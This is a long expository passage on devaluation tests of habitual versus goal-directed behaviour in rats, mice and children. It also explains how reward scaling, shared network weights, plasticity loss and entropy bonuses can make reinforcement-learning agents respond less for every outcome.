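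In one experiment, 13 hungry rats learned to press for sucrose solution. Before the test, seven had food but no water for a day, and the other six remained hungry. The thirsty rats pressed less than the hungry ones in a test without sucrose (p < 0.05). Afterwards, the two groups drank similar amounts of freely available sucrose, and the difference in pressing remained when the researchers adjusted for how much each rat drank. Pressing had fallen even though the sucrose seemed to be worth as much as before. Without the drinking test, an experimenter might have concluded that thirst had devalued the sucrose and that the rats were goal-directed.

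In the second experiment, 19 rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learned to press, some for sucrose pellets and others for sucrose solution. The researchers then made about half of each group thirsty. Thirsty rats drank more of the solution than the others did, but thirst had no reliable effect on pressing for either outcome. Niv and colleagues suggest that a rise in general drive cancelled out the generalization decrement. That is possible, but they did not measure the two separately, and with only four or five rats in each condition, they could have missed a moderate effect.

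Training two levers in the same place for different outcomes would remove much of this ambiguity, because general drive and a change of state should affect both levers. Satiety with one food is a safer way to produce a difference between the levers than hunger or thirst, which may change the value of both outcomes at once.

### How losing one food can slow everything down

The global declines described so far were side effects of the devaluation procedure, but a global decline can also be a sensible response to the loss of one outcome. *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) explains this with a model in which a rat decides both what to do next and how many seconds, *t*, to take over it. Acting quickly takes more effort. The model sets this effort at *C*/*t*, where *C* is a constant for each action, so taking half as long doubles the effort. Acting slowly means giving up other rewards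 the rat could earn in the meantime. If it earns an average of *R* units of reward per second, after subtracting its effort, it gives up *R* × *t* units by taking *t* seconds.

The best delay makes the sum *C*/*t* + *R* × *t* as small as possible. Waiting slightly longer saves effort at a rate of *C*/*t*² and loses reward at a rate of *R*. At the best delay these rates are equal, which gives

*t* = √(*C*/*R*).

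Suppose that *C* is 1 and the rat earns an average of *R* = 0.25 units per second. Its best delay is 2 seconds, or 30 presses a minute. If one of two equally good foods becomes worthless and *R* halves to 0.125, the best delay rises by 41 percent to 2.83 seconds. The rat then makes about 21 presses a minute, or 29 percent fewer.

The formula does not include which food an action earns. *C* can differ between pressing a lever and grooming, but *R* is the same for both, so a drop in *R* slows every action by the same proportion. This would also explain why hungry rats sometimes work harder for water. Food is worth more to them, so their time is more valuable and they do everything else faster.

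The formula is exact only when rewards depend on the number of presses. When they depend on elapsed time, waiting also makes the next press more likely to be rewarded, which complicates the calculation. A higher *R* still makes faster responding worthwhile.

How far *R* falls depends on what the rat does. If it keeps dividing its presses evenly between the levers, it makes the same effort for half the reward, so *R* falls by more than half. In the simplest version of the model, where the rat only presses, *R* drops to a quarter and the best delay doubles to 4 seconds. If the rat can switch entirely to the sucrose lever and earn just as much there, *R* does not fall and the rat has no reason to slow down. A halving of *R* lies between these extremes.

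The rat's choice of lever depends instead on what each food is worth now. In *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, Niv (2007) calls motivation's effect on which action an animal chooses "directing" and its effect on speed "energizing". The two effects can occur together. Suppose the rat in the example first divided its 30 presses a minute equally between the levers. The table shows what happens if *R* halves and the rat either has no preference or prefers the sucrose lever by two to one.

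| Presses per minute | Pellet lever | Sucrose lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before devaluation | 15 | 15 |
| Slower, with no preference | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Slower, with the sucrose lever preferred | 7.1 | 14.1 |

In the last row, the rat takes 41 percent longer over every press, including those on the sucrose lever. The count on that lever hardly changes because the rat now makes two thirds of its presses there. Someone who looked only at the counts might think devaluation had not affected responding on the sucrose lever. Niv, Daw and colleagues recommend timing individual responses because the number of presses in a session also depends on how long the animal spends eating, so it can be a poor guide to speed.

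A simulation in Niv, Daw and Dayan's *How fast to work* shows the two effects separately. When the researchers made food worth 50 percent more to a simulated rat, it chose to press the lever more often and do other things, such as grooming, less often. But when it did groom, it groomed faster. Raising *R* by 4 percent, without changing what the lever earned, also made both kinds of action faster.

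According to Niv, an animal acting out of habit cannot switch to the action with the more valuable outcome until it has relearned what each action is worth. It can change how fast it responds sooner than that, provided it has some idea of whether its average reward will go up or down. Niv makes this argument about hunger and thirst, but it extends to a single devalued food if the rat takes that food into account when it estimates its average reward. The middle row of the table would then describe a rat pressing both levers out of habit, but more slowly because one food has lost its value.

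A general drop in responding is a serious problem for a test with one lever. If devaluing the food slows a rat's habitual pressing, a control group whose food is still attractive would press more, and the difference between the groups would look like evidence of goal-directed action. With two levers, the slower habit would produce no preference for either one.

Niv, Daw and colleagues also propose that the brain's background dopamine level represents *R*, but the evidence is mixed. Neuroscience News' *The Role of Dopamine in Motivation and Learning* describes a 2015 experiment in which dopamine levels rose and fell from minute to minute with reward rate and with how vigorously the subjects worked. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the proposal in healthy people and found that dopamine affected vigour regardless of the value of the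 rewards they were giving up. The formula for the best delay could be right even if something other than dopamine represents *R*.

Papageorgiou and colleagues found both a general and a specific effect of devaluing one food in the same rats. After the rats had eaten a meal of one food, the signals for both foods triggered less dopamine when they first appeared than in an ordinary hungry session, and the drop was no larger for the food the rats had eaten. Dopamine differed between the foods moments later, when the levers came out and the rats were responding but had not yet received any food. Over the whole session, the rats less often chose the food they had eaten. The study measured brief bursts of dopamine, not the background level in the model, so its results are not a direct test of the formula.

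## What the choice design itself changes, and when to use one action instead

Using two levers lets an experimenter distinguish a loss of interest in one outcome from a general drop in pressing, but it can also change what the rat learns. A rat trained with both levers available together may stay goal-directed long after a rat trained with one lever has formed a habit. An experimenter who uses two levers to test whether long practice produces habits may therefore miss habits that would have formed with one.

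When rats have only one lever, long training can make their pressing insensitive to devaluation, as it did for Adams's rats after 500 rewarded presses. In their second paper on devaluation, published in 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two or more responses for different foods. Even after extensive training, these rats responded less for a food that had lost its value.

Klossek and colleagues write that the rats in that study could choose between the responses during training. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the training only as interleaved, which could also mean that the rats practised one response at a time. Either way, Colwill and Rescorla's rats had both more responses and more foods than Adams's, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference kept the rats sensitive to devaluation.

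In 2004, Holland separated the effect of having two responses from the effect of having two foods. He gave two groups of rats the same long training with two responses. In one group each response earned a different food, and in the other both earned the same food. Only the rats with two foods were sensitive to devaluation afterwards, so having two responses is not enough to preserve that sensitivity.

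In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether receiving two foods is enough to keep rats' lever pressing sensitive to a food's value. One group could press two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for a sugar solution. A second group had one lever that earned one of these foods, while the other food arrived at the same rate whatever the rats did. In both groups, a press earned food only after some time had passed, which favours habits. After 20 sessions, the researchers gave the rats an aversion to one food. The rats with two levers then pressed much less for the devalued food, but the rats with one lever pressed as much whichever food had been devalued.

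The rats trained with two levers showed the same effect when tested with only one, so their sensitivity came from having a choice during training rather than during the test.

### Forty-two children and two cartoons

Kosaki and Dickinson's one-lever rats earned one food and received the other free. Klossek and colleagues point out that a rat may process free food differently from food it has worked for. In their own experiment, every child therefore earned both outcomes.

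The 42 children, aged three to four, touched pictures of a red and a green butterfly on a screen. Each butterfly played 11-second clips from a different cartoon series. The number of touches needed to start a clip varied randomly from one to five, so that the children would keep touching for a while when the clips stopped.

Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial and could touch either. The other half saw one butterfly at a time, in a mixed order, until they had earned ten clips from each series. Klossek and colleagues then devalued one series by playing its three clips five times in a row. For the next minute, all the children saw both butterflies on the screen, but touching them did nothing.

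| | Choice training | Single-action training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 21 | 21 |
| Average clips earned from the two series | 10.1 and 9.5 | 10 and 10 |
| Preference for the butterfly with the valued cartoon | F = 13.1, p = 0.001 | F < 1 |
| Touches per second on that butterfly in the test | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Only the children who had been free to choose in training favoured the cartoon that had not been devalued. Seeing two butterflies at once was new to the other children, but it does not seem to have disrupted them much, because they touched the valued butterfly about as often as the choice group did.

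The direct comparison between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.044), so the experiment alone is modest evidence. But its result is consistent with those of the rat experiments, and it rules out the explanation that one group had earned only one outcome.

It is less certain that the single-action group had formed a habit. These children had practised for about six minutes, and Klossek and colleagues did not check whether the children knew which butterfly played which cartoon. They also did not test any children earlier in training, so they cannot say whether the single-action group had ever been sensitive to the cartoons' value. In another study, two-year-olds were sensitive to value after learning a single action, although the procedure differed.

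### Why a choice might keep an action goal-directed

Adams and Holland each proposed that long training changes how an animal remembers the outcome. At first, a rat remembers how the pellets taste and smell, but after earning hundreds of them, it may remember only that pressing leads to something good. Devaluation changes the rat's reaction to a particular taste, so it cannot affect pressing if the rat no longer connects pressing with that taste. A rat that earns two foods has a reason to remember them separately.

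This explains why Holland's rats needed two different foods, but it does not easily explain the children's results, since all the children earned both cartoons in about equal numbers.

Dickinson's explanation is about what the subject learns from not acting. A child who touches the red butterfly when both are present learns that the green butterfly's cartoon does not play when the green one is left untouched. If only the green butterfly is present, the child has to touch it before anything else happens, and so never learns what would happen without touching it.

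Perez and Dickinson turn this idea into a mathematical model. The model divides a simulated rat's memory of the recent past into 20-second periods and counts the presses and pellets in each. It calculates the correlation between the two counts, which is near 1 if pellets come mostly when the rat presses a lot and near 0 if they come regardless of how much it presses. The higher the correlation, the stronger the goal-directed part of the rat's pressing.

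Suppose that one rat has only a pellet lever, and that another also has a sucrose lever and switches between them every 20 seconds. Over two minutes, they might have these counts:

| 20-second period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lever: presses | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| One lever: pellets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two levers: presses on the pellet lever | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
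| Two levers: pellets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rat with one lever presses so steadily that it cannot notice any connection between how much it presses and how many pellets it gets, so the correlation between them is 0. For the rat with two levers, the correlation is about 0.63, because no pellets come while it is pressing the other lever. If both levers earned pellets, some would also arrive during those periods and the correlation would disappear, which the model must predict to explain Holland's result.

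The model adds this goal-directed strength, *g*, to a habit strength, *h*, which grows with reward. Once the food is worthless, only *h* is left. If *g* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.5, devaluation lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.5. If *g* has already fallen to 0, devaluation leaves the total at 0.5 and the rat looks purely habitual. In the simulations, habit strength still reached its maximum when the rat had a choice, but *g* did not fade away. A rat that passes the choice test may therefore also have a strong habit.

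Perez and Dickinson knew the experimental results when they built the model, and they took the simulated rats' rate of switching from Kosaki and Dickinson's data, so the model's fit to those data is weak support. Better support comes from a 2010 experiment by DeRusso and others, in which each animal had only one action. Long training led to a habit when the time until the next reward varied unpredictably, but not when it was fixed. With a fixed interval, animals pause after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their rate of responding keeps changing and the correlation between responding and reward persists. If this explanation is right, a choice helps keep actions goal-directed because it makes responding uneven, and a single action can stay goal-directed for the same reason.

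Other results are harder for the model to explain. In experiments by Thrailkill and others, rats earned food on a single lever only while a signal was on. With a 30-second signal, pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions if only half of the signals included a reward, but it became a habit if every signal did, even though the rats earned food at the same rate. The model should predict the opposite, because pressing and food seem to go together more closely when every signal brings food. Perhaps a reliable reward leaves the rat with little reason to keep track of what its pressing achieves.

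### Rats that kept choosing saccharin

Offering a choice during training does not always preserve sensitivity to devaluation. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) trained 20 rats to press one lever for saccharin-sweetened water and another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. The rats first used the levers in separate sessions, then had daily sessions with eight choices between the two. They chose cocaine about 27 percent of the time.

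Before the test, half of the rats drank their fill of saccharin solution and the other half had plain water. Water is a fair control because it also fills the rats with liquid and, like saccharin, has no calories. Both levers were then available for ten minutes, but neither delivered anything. Both groups pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, and the size of this preference did not differ between them (F = 0.004).

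Vandaele and colleagues repeated the test after making half of the rats ill three times, each time after they drank saccharin. These rats' saccharin intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, but they still pressed the saccharin lever as much as the other rats did. They also drank less saccharin than the others after each test, so a failed devaluation cannot easily explain their lever pressing.

The same laboratory had found something similar in thirsty rats. According to *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, letting the rats drink first cut their water consumption by 80 percent, but they still pressed the water lever every time it was presented alone.

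Vandaele and colleagues suggest that the rats liked saccharin so much more than cocaine that they didn't need to compare the two. They draw on a theory by Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which the brain can either use a stored average of how rewarding an action has been or work out what the action will lead to now, and relies on whichever estimate is more certain. A rat has to consider each outcome when two foods are similar in value, but the stored average is good enough when it clearly prefers one. Vandaele and colleagues propose testing this with a weaker saccharin solution that rats like about as much as cocaine.

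The way the levers appeared may also have mattered. They slid into the chamber to start each choice and slid out to end it, which can quickly make pressing automatic. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* had only one lever, which also appeared at the start of each trial. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive. Cocaine can also speed up habit formation, although Vandaele and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that had received cocaine remained goal-directed when choosing between two ordinary foods.

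The order of training is another possible explanation. Before their first choice, the rats could earn up to 300 saccharin rewards with only one lever present. A habit may have formed by then, and a few dozen choices may not have been enough to undo it. In Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment, by contrast, the rats had both levers throughout the 20 sessions.

There was also no test with cocaine devalued. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* explains that researchers have no effective way to devalue an intravenous drug. When the choice is between food and such a drug, they can therefore run only the half of the usual design in which the food is devalued.

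### One lever, with a meal of something else as the control

An experimenter can train one action, without a choice test, and still control for some general effects. Adams and Dickinson did this by giving their control rats an aversion to a food the rats had received without working for it. A common alternative uses satiety and tests each animal twice, once after a meal of the food it has worked for and once after a meal of ordinary chow.

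Jackson, Houston and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, used this design to compare ordinary laboratory mice with BTBR mice, an inbred strain used to study autism. The mice pressed a single lever for purified food pellets. For eight days every press earned a pellet, and for four more days rewards depended on elapsed time. Each mouse was then tested twice, once after an hour of unlimited access to the pellets and once after an hour with the grain food it ate at home. Half of the mice had the pellets first. Each test lasted five minutes and delivered no food.

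A mouse is likely to be full after eating either pellets or chow, so fullness alone is a poor explanation if it presses less after the pellets than after the chow. The 15 BTBR mice in the test pressed less after eating pellets (p = 0.032), while the 20 ordinary mice showed no significant difference (p = 0.17). Jackson and colleagues conclude that the ordinary mice had formed a habit and the BTBR mice had not.

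The evidence for a difference between the strains is weaker than these two results suggest. A p-value of 0.17 does not show that devaluation had no effect, and Jackson and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of its effect in each strain. They also ran a test in which pellets came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which delayed the next one. BTBR mice pressed less in this test, but the gap between the strains did not change reliably over the session. The BTBR mice had also pressed less later in training, so their lower rate could be a general difference in pressing. The evidence from females was better, because pressing fell faster in BTBR females than in ordinary females.

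The chow control works only if the two meals are equally filling. If mice like the pellets better, they may eat more of them and press less simply because they are fuller. Experimenters should weigh both meals, as Iguchi (2017) did with rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. They can also replace the chow with a food more like the earned one. In the lever-insertion study, rats that worked for sucrose got maltodextrin as the control meal, and rats that worked for grain pellets got sucrose. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* also used sucrose and maltodextrin, which have similar calories, whereas an earlier experiment had compared sucrose with water.

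Even a perfectly matched meal leaves one general effect uncontrolled. A mouse that has eaten pellets can expect nothing good from the only action it has learned, whereas one that has eaten chow can still expect to earn something good from its lever. Niv's model implies that even a habit may therefore slow down after pellets.

Insensitivity to devaluation is also ambiguous when rats are trained on only one lever. Iguchi tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training on a single lever, and only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. The 16-day group may have formed a habit. That explanation is unlikely for the 2-day group, which may not yet have learned what outcome pressing the lever produced.

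### When to offer the choice only at the test

Kosaki and Dickinson's result suggests a way to keep the control that two levers provide without changing what the rat learns. The experimenter trains each action in its own sessions, with its own outcome, so the rat does not switch between actions during training. Both actions are available together only in the test.

| Design | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
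| --- | --- | --- |
| One lever, with an aversion to a free food as the control | Illness and having an aversion | Whether free food matters as much to the rat as earned food |
| One lever, with another meal as the control | Fullness and differences between animals | Unequal meals, and slowing because the only earned food has lost value |
| Two levers, trained separately and tested together | Fullness, illness and general slowing | Whether the new sight of both levers weakens a habit |
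| Two levers, available together throughout | Fullness, illness and general slowing | Whether training with one lever would have led to a habit |

The children's results show that a choice test can detect insensitivity to devaluation after separate training, but insensitivity does not always follow such training. In the 2001 rat experiment, where each lever had its own sessions, the sham-operated rats were sensitive. Their training was fairly short and tied rewards to the number of presses, both of which favour goal-directed action.

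Training does not guarantee a habit, however long it lasts. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer practice, including one that compared 32 training trials per stimulus with 160. Finding goal-directed action after long training therefore does not show that the choice in the test produced it.

If the experimenter is concerned that the rat is not used to seeing both levers together, the test can present them one at a time, in a balanced order, and the experimenter can compare the two response rates. The difference may be smaller than in a choice test because the rat cannot leave one lever for the other.

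Training with a choice is still useful when the study is not about how habits form. To test whether brain damage stops rats from using the value of food, a researcher needs healthy rats that reliably use it, and a choice in training makes this more likely. The saccharin result is another reason to use two outcomes of similar value.

A single action makes sense when a second is impractical. Six of Jackson and colleagues' 22 BTBR mice never learned to press even one lever, and a harder task might have excluded more. With only one action, the experimenter should use a control meal that resembles the earned food, weigh what each animal eats, and test each animal after each type of meal. Timing another behavior during the test, such as grooming, would help show whether the animal has slowed down in general.

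## How an artificial agent comes to respond less for everything

An artificial agent cannot get full or sick, but devaluing one outcome can still make it pursue every outcome less. One of the methods that Schulz and Scheuber describe is to set an outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. This requires further training, which can also change how much every reward counts, lower the agent's estimates of what its other actions will earn, or make its choices more random.

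Most of these agents take one action per step, so they cannot slow down as the rat in Niv's model does when its average reward falls. Instead, they respond less for everything by spending more of their steps on something else, such as standing still.

### From values to choices

Many agents estimate a value, *Q*, for each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a training algorithm that moves the policy towards this rule with every update.

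Suppose an agent can go left for one outcome, go right for another, or stay idle. Going left and going right each have a value of 2, idling has a value of 0, and *T* is 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of going left is 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1), or 0.47. The table shows how three changes affect the agent's choices.

| Change | Left | Right | Idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
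| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| The value of going left falls to 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Every value is a quarter as large | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| The temperature is four times as high | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

If only the left outcome loses its value, the agent goes right more often than before, because the steps it no longer spends going left have to go to something else. Cutting every value to a quarter produces a global decline in responding, in which the agent goes left and right 18 percent less often and idles almost four times as often.

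The last two rows are identical because exp(0.25*Q*/*T*) equals exp(*Q*/(4*T*)). An evaluator cannot tell from any number of choices whether the agent's values shrank or its temperature rose, and needs the training program's logs to find out.

A general change can also weaken an existing preference. If going left is worth 3 and going right is worth 2, the agent goes left on 73 percent of the steps on which it goes left or right. If every value is cut to a quarter, that share falls to 56 percent. An evaluator who had just devalued the left outcome might mistake this drop for a specific effect, so the scoring has to correct for it.

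### Dividing rewards by their spread

A reward of 1,000 changes a network much more than a reward of 1, so many training programs bring rewards to a standard size. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe how the standard code for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, does this. After each reward *r*, the code updates a running total,

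*R*(new) = *γ* × *R*(old) + *r*,

where *γ* is slightly below 1, so that older rewards count for less. It then divides each reward by the standard deviation of these totals, a measure of their spread. When Engstrom and colleagues switched this and three other details of the code on and off in every combination, their simulated robots needed the scaling to reach the highest rewards.

Devaluing one outcome can make the other count for less in training, as a simplified case without running totals shows. An agent earns two outcomes equally often, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. Their mean is 1.5 and each lies 0.5 away from it, so the spread is 0.5 and the second outcome counts as 1/0.5 = 2. The evaluator then turns the first outcome into a penalty of 10. The mean becomes −4.5, the spread becomes 5.5, and the second outcome counts as 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18. The second outcome is still worth 1 in the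 simulated world, but it now counts one-eleventh as much in training.

Once the agent has trained until its values match these rewards, with idling valued at 0 and a temperature of 1, it moves right on only 51 percent of its steps and idles on 42 percent. If the program had kept the old spread, the agent would move right on 88 percent of its steps and idle on 12 percent.

Removing a large reward has the opposite effect. If the outcomes are worth 10 and 1, the spread is 4.5 and the second outcome counts as 0.22. Setting the first to zero reduces the spread to 0.5, so the second then counts as 2. The agent will pursue the second outcome more, partly because the scale has changed. If the outcomes are worth 2 and 1, setting the first to zero leaves the spread at 0.5, so the second outcome counts the same as before.

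Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can magnify even tiny rewards when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation can then be close to zero. Their agent, Dreamer, divides by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its returns (the total rewards it expects from each point on), but never by less than 1. A penalty that affects fewer than 5 percent of returns therefore has little effect on this range, but a common penalty still widens it and so shrinks all the other returns.

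The speed of the change depends on how the program averages. Even when a program averages over all of training, a few large penalties can raise the spread because they lie so far from the mean. If only 1 percent of the rewards in the example come from the devaluation phase, the spread still rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which nearly halves how much the second outcome counts. Other programs gradually give old rewards less weight. Their spread rises faster, but it also falls back once the agent avoids the penalty.

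*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes PopArt, a way to rescale the values a network is trained to predict without disturbing what it has already learned. PopArt keeps a running mean *μ* and spread *σ* of these values and trains the network on (*Y* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *Y* is the value in its original units. After each new *Y*, it updates the mean to (1 − *β*)*μ* + *βY*, where *β* is a small step size, and updates the average of *Y*² in the same way. It then calculates the spread from *σ*² = average of *Y*² − *μ*².

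Changing only *μ* and *σ* would make the old estimates wrong. In the example with outcomes worth 2 and 1, the network learns to output −1 for the second outcome, because (1 − 1.5)/0.5 = −1. After the penalty, the same output would represent −4.5 − 5.5 = −10, the value of the penalty. PopArt prevents this by multiplying the weights of the network's last layer by *σ*(old)/*σ*(new) and adjusting its offset. The network then outputs 1 for the second outcome, which represents its correct value, −4.5 + 5.5 = 1.

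PopArt therefore preserves the value estimates, but not necessarily the choices. If the program also divides the policy's learning signal by *σ*, a one-point difference in reward moves the policy one-eleventh as much as before. This change can happen quickly. The PopArt agents in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) used a step size of 0.001, and at that rate new data make up half of the average after about 700 updates.

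Language models often learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt at a task against a small group of attempts. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose a group has three attempts, in which the model goes left, goes right and idles, and idling earns 0. If the left outcome is worth 0 and the right outcome 1, going right scores 2.12 more than idling. If the left outcome is instead a penalty of 10, the difference falls to 0.20, so training favors going right over idling much less strongly.

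Some programs also clip rewards, which can prevent devaluation from working. Van Hasselt and colleagues mention a game-playing agent whose program cut every reward above 1 down to 1, including the 1,600 points for eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man*. If an evaluator reduced those points to 10, the agent would still receive 1. It would keep chasing ghosts, and the evaluator might wrongly call this a habit.

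In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how reward scale affects performance in Catch, a simple game. When Luo multiplied all rewards by 1,000, a standard algorithm called A2C scored 0.002, where 1 is perfect play, while A2C with PopArt scored 0.996. With very small rewards, both scored close to zero, so shrinking rewards can harm performance even with PopArt. These agents learned the game at the altered scale, so their scores don't predict how far a trained agent would decline.

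Rescaling is easy to recognise if the program logs the running spread, which jumps when the devaluation phase starts even though the original reward for the other outcome stays the same. A fixed scale avoids the jump, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that a constant worked as well as the running spread for simulated robots.

### How zero reward for one outcome lowers the value of another

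Even if the scale stays the same, training on a worthless outcome can lower the estimated value of other outcomes, because a network uses many of the same weights to estimate all of them. When the agent takes action *a*, the value of another action *b* changes by approximately

Δ*Q*(*b*) = *η* × *δ* × (*g*ₐ · *g*_b).

Here *η* is the step size and *δ* is the error, which is the result minus the estimate for *a*. Each *g* lists how strongly each weight affects that action's estimated value, and the product *g*ₐ · *g*_b is large when the two values depend on the same weights. If the result of *a* is lower than estimated, *δ* is negative, and the estimated value of *b* falls too.

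In a very small network, the value of going left might be the sum of two weights, one for reaching any item and one for the left item. The value of going right is the same shared weight plus one for the right item. All three weights are 1, so both actions have a value of 2. The evaluator then trains the agent on the left item alone, with no reward. Each update lowers the shared weight and the left weight equally, until both are 0. The value of going right has dropped from 2 to 1, although the agent never went right in this phase.

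If idling uses none of these weights and keeps its value of 0, the agent will now go right on 58 percent of its steps, compared with 79 percent if only the left item had lost value. If the value of idling had also dropped by 1, the agent would have favored going right over idling as strongly as before, because the rule depends only on differences between values.

This kind of decline shows up in the logs as a fall in the value of going right during a phase when the agent only went left, while the spread of rewards and the temperature stay constant. The program has to log each action's value separately, because an average over all actions would also fall if only one action lost value.

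If acting carries a penalty, a modest loss of value may stop an agent altogether. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) penalized a PPO agent for every step forward in a simulated grid. Without a penalty, 81 percent of its actions were steps forward. That share fell only to 73 and 71 percent at the two lowest penalties, but to zero at the two highest. Prasad raised the penalty and left the goal's value alone, but lowering that value would also shift the balance between the two.

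### Damage to the network's ability to learn

A long period without reward can do more lasting damage. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. An agent that almost never receives a reward can predict its future rewards well by always predicting zero. In several agents, the network's internal signals shrank until the network could hardly distinguish one situation from another.

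Lyle and colleagues measured this with what they call feature rank. They fed 5,000 game states into the network and recorded the outputs of its last hidden layer. Feature rank is the number of independent directions in which those outputs vary by more than a small threshold (the number of singular values above the threshold). It was lower in *Montezuma's Revenge* than in *Pong*, where points are frequent. One agent, playing a version of *Pong* with rare rewards, learned the game only after its feature rank recovered. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that agents can recover from such a collapse but do not improve until they have.

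A devaluation phase creates similar conditions if the agent receives the worthless outcome and no other reward. But the agents Lyle and colleagues studied had received few rewards from the start. An agent that has already learned to earn two outcomes may be less affected, especially if the phase is short.

Plasticity loss is a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn. By itself, it would not make an agent respond less in a test without further training, because the agent would still use what it had already learned. It is more likely to prevent the agent from learning that an outcome has become worthless, which would make a goal-directed agent look habitual. It could also slow the agent's recovery when the evaluator retrains it for a second test.

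The causes are still under study. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and uses the agent's performance as a rough measure of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes mathematically. One is that the gradients, which determine how each weight should change, weaken.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. This is mildly reassuring for devaluation, which comes after training, although they did not change the value of any outcome. In the hardest noisy tasks, agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable. Wide swings in an agent's value estimates during devaluation are therefore not enough to conclude that its network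 has lost plasticity.

An evaluator can test for plasticity loss by copying the network before and after devaluation and training both copies on the same new predictions. Lyle and colleagues did something similar when they gave agents saved at different points in training 50,000 steps to learn random targets. In most games, the later versions did modestly worse. If the copy made after devaluation learns as well as the one made before, plasticity loss probably doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

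### Low values in a healthy network

Value estimates can also correctly fall to near zero. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The agent earned 1 point the first time it reached each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.1 points whenever its health rose or fell.

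At the start of an episode, the agent's estimate of its future reward was high. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues describe, the estimate had dropped to near zero by step 300, when the agent had reached almost every achievement. It rose again briefly at step 610, when the agent found a diamond. The network was correctly predicting that little reward remained. Training cannot have damaged the network during these episodes, because the network did not change.

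The agent had no memory of earlier steps, but its inventory was a good guide to what it had already achieved. Naderi and colleagues took an early and a late scene from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89 percent of the pairs, the late inventory produced a lower estimate than the early one in both scenes.

In 69 percent of episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ended the episode without a penalty. Just before it did so, its estimate of future reward was negative in 72 percent of cases, and its food, water or energy was almost always low. If any of these had run out, it would have lost health, and therefore points. Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. This agent no longer ended episodes this way and succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements.

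Each version came from a single training run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other agents. But the behaviour matters for a devaluation test because if the evaluator removes an agent's main source of reward, ending the episode early may become its best option, and it will then collect less of everything.

The evaluator can distinguish a correct forecast from damage by returning the agent to a situation where plenty of reward is still available. The Crafter agent's estimates were high again at the start of each new episode, whereas a damaged network's estimates would stay low.

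### When the bonus for randomness outweighs the rewards

An agent that always takes the action it currently values most may never discover a better one. Many training programs therefore add a bonus for entropy, which is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each action and Σ means adding up over all actions. With three actions, *H* ranges from 0, when the agent always takes the same one, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The program trains the agent to earn as much reward plus *T* × *H* as possible, and the best choices under this goal follow the exp(*Q*/*T*) rule.

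If every value shrinks to a quarter while *T* stays the same, the bonus matters four times as much relative to the values. In the opening example, entropy rises from 0.89 to 1.07, close to its maximum. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, which chose almost uniformly and learned poorly when rewards were very small. With very large rewards, it learned quickly at first but settled too early on mediocre behaviour.

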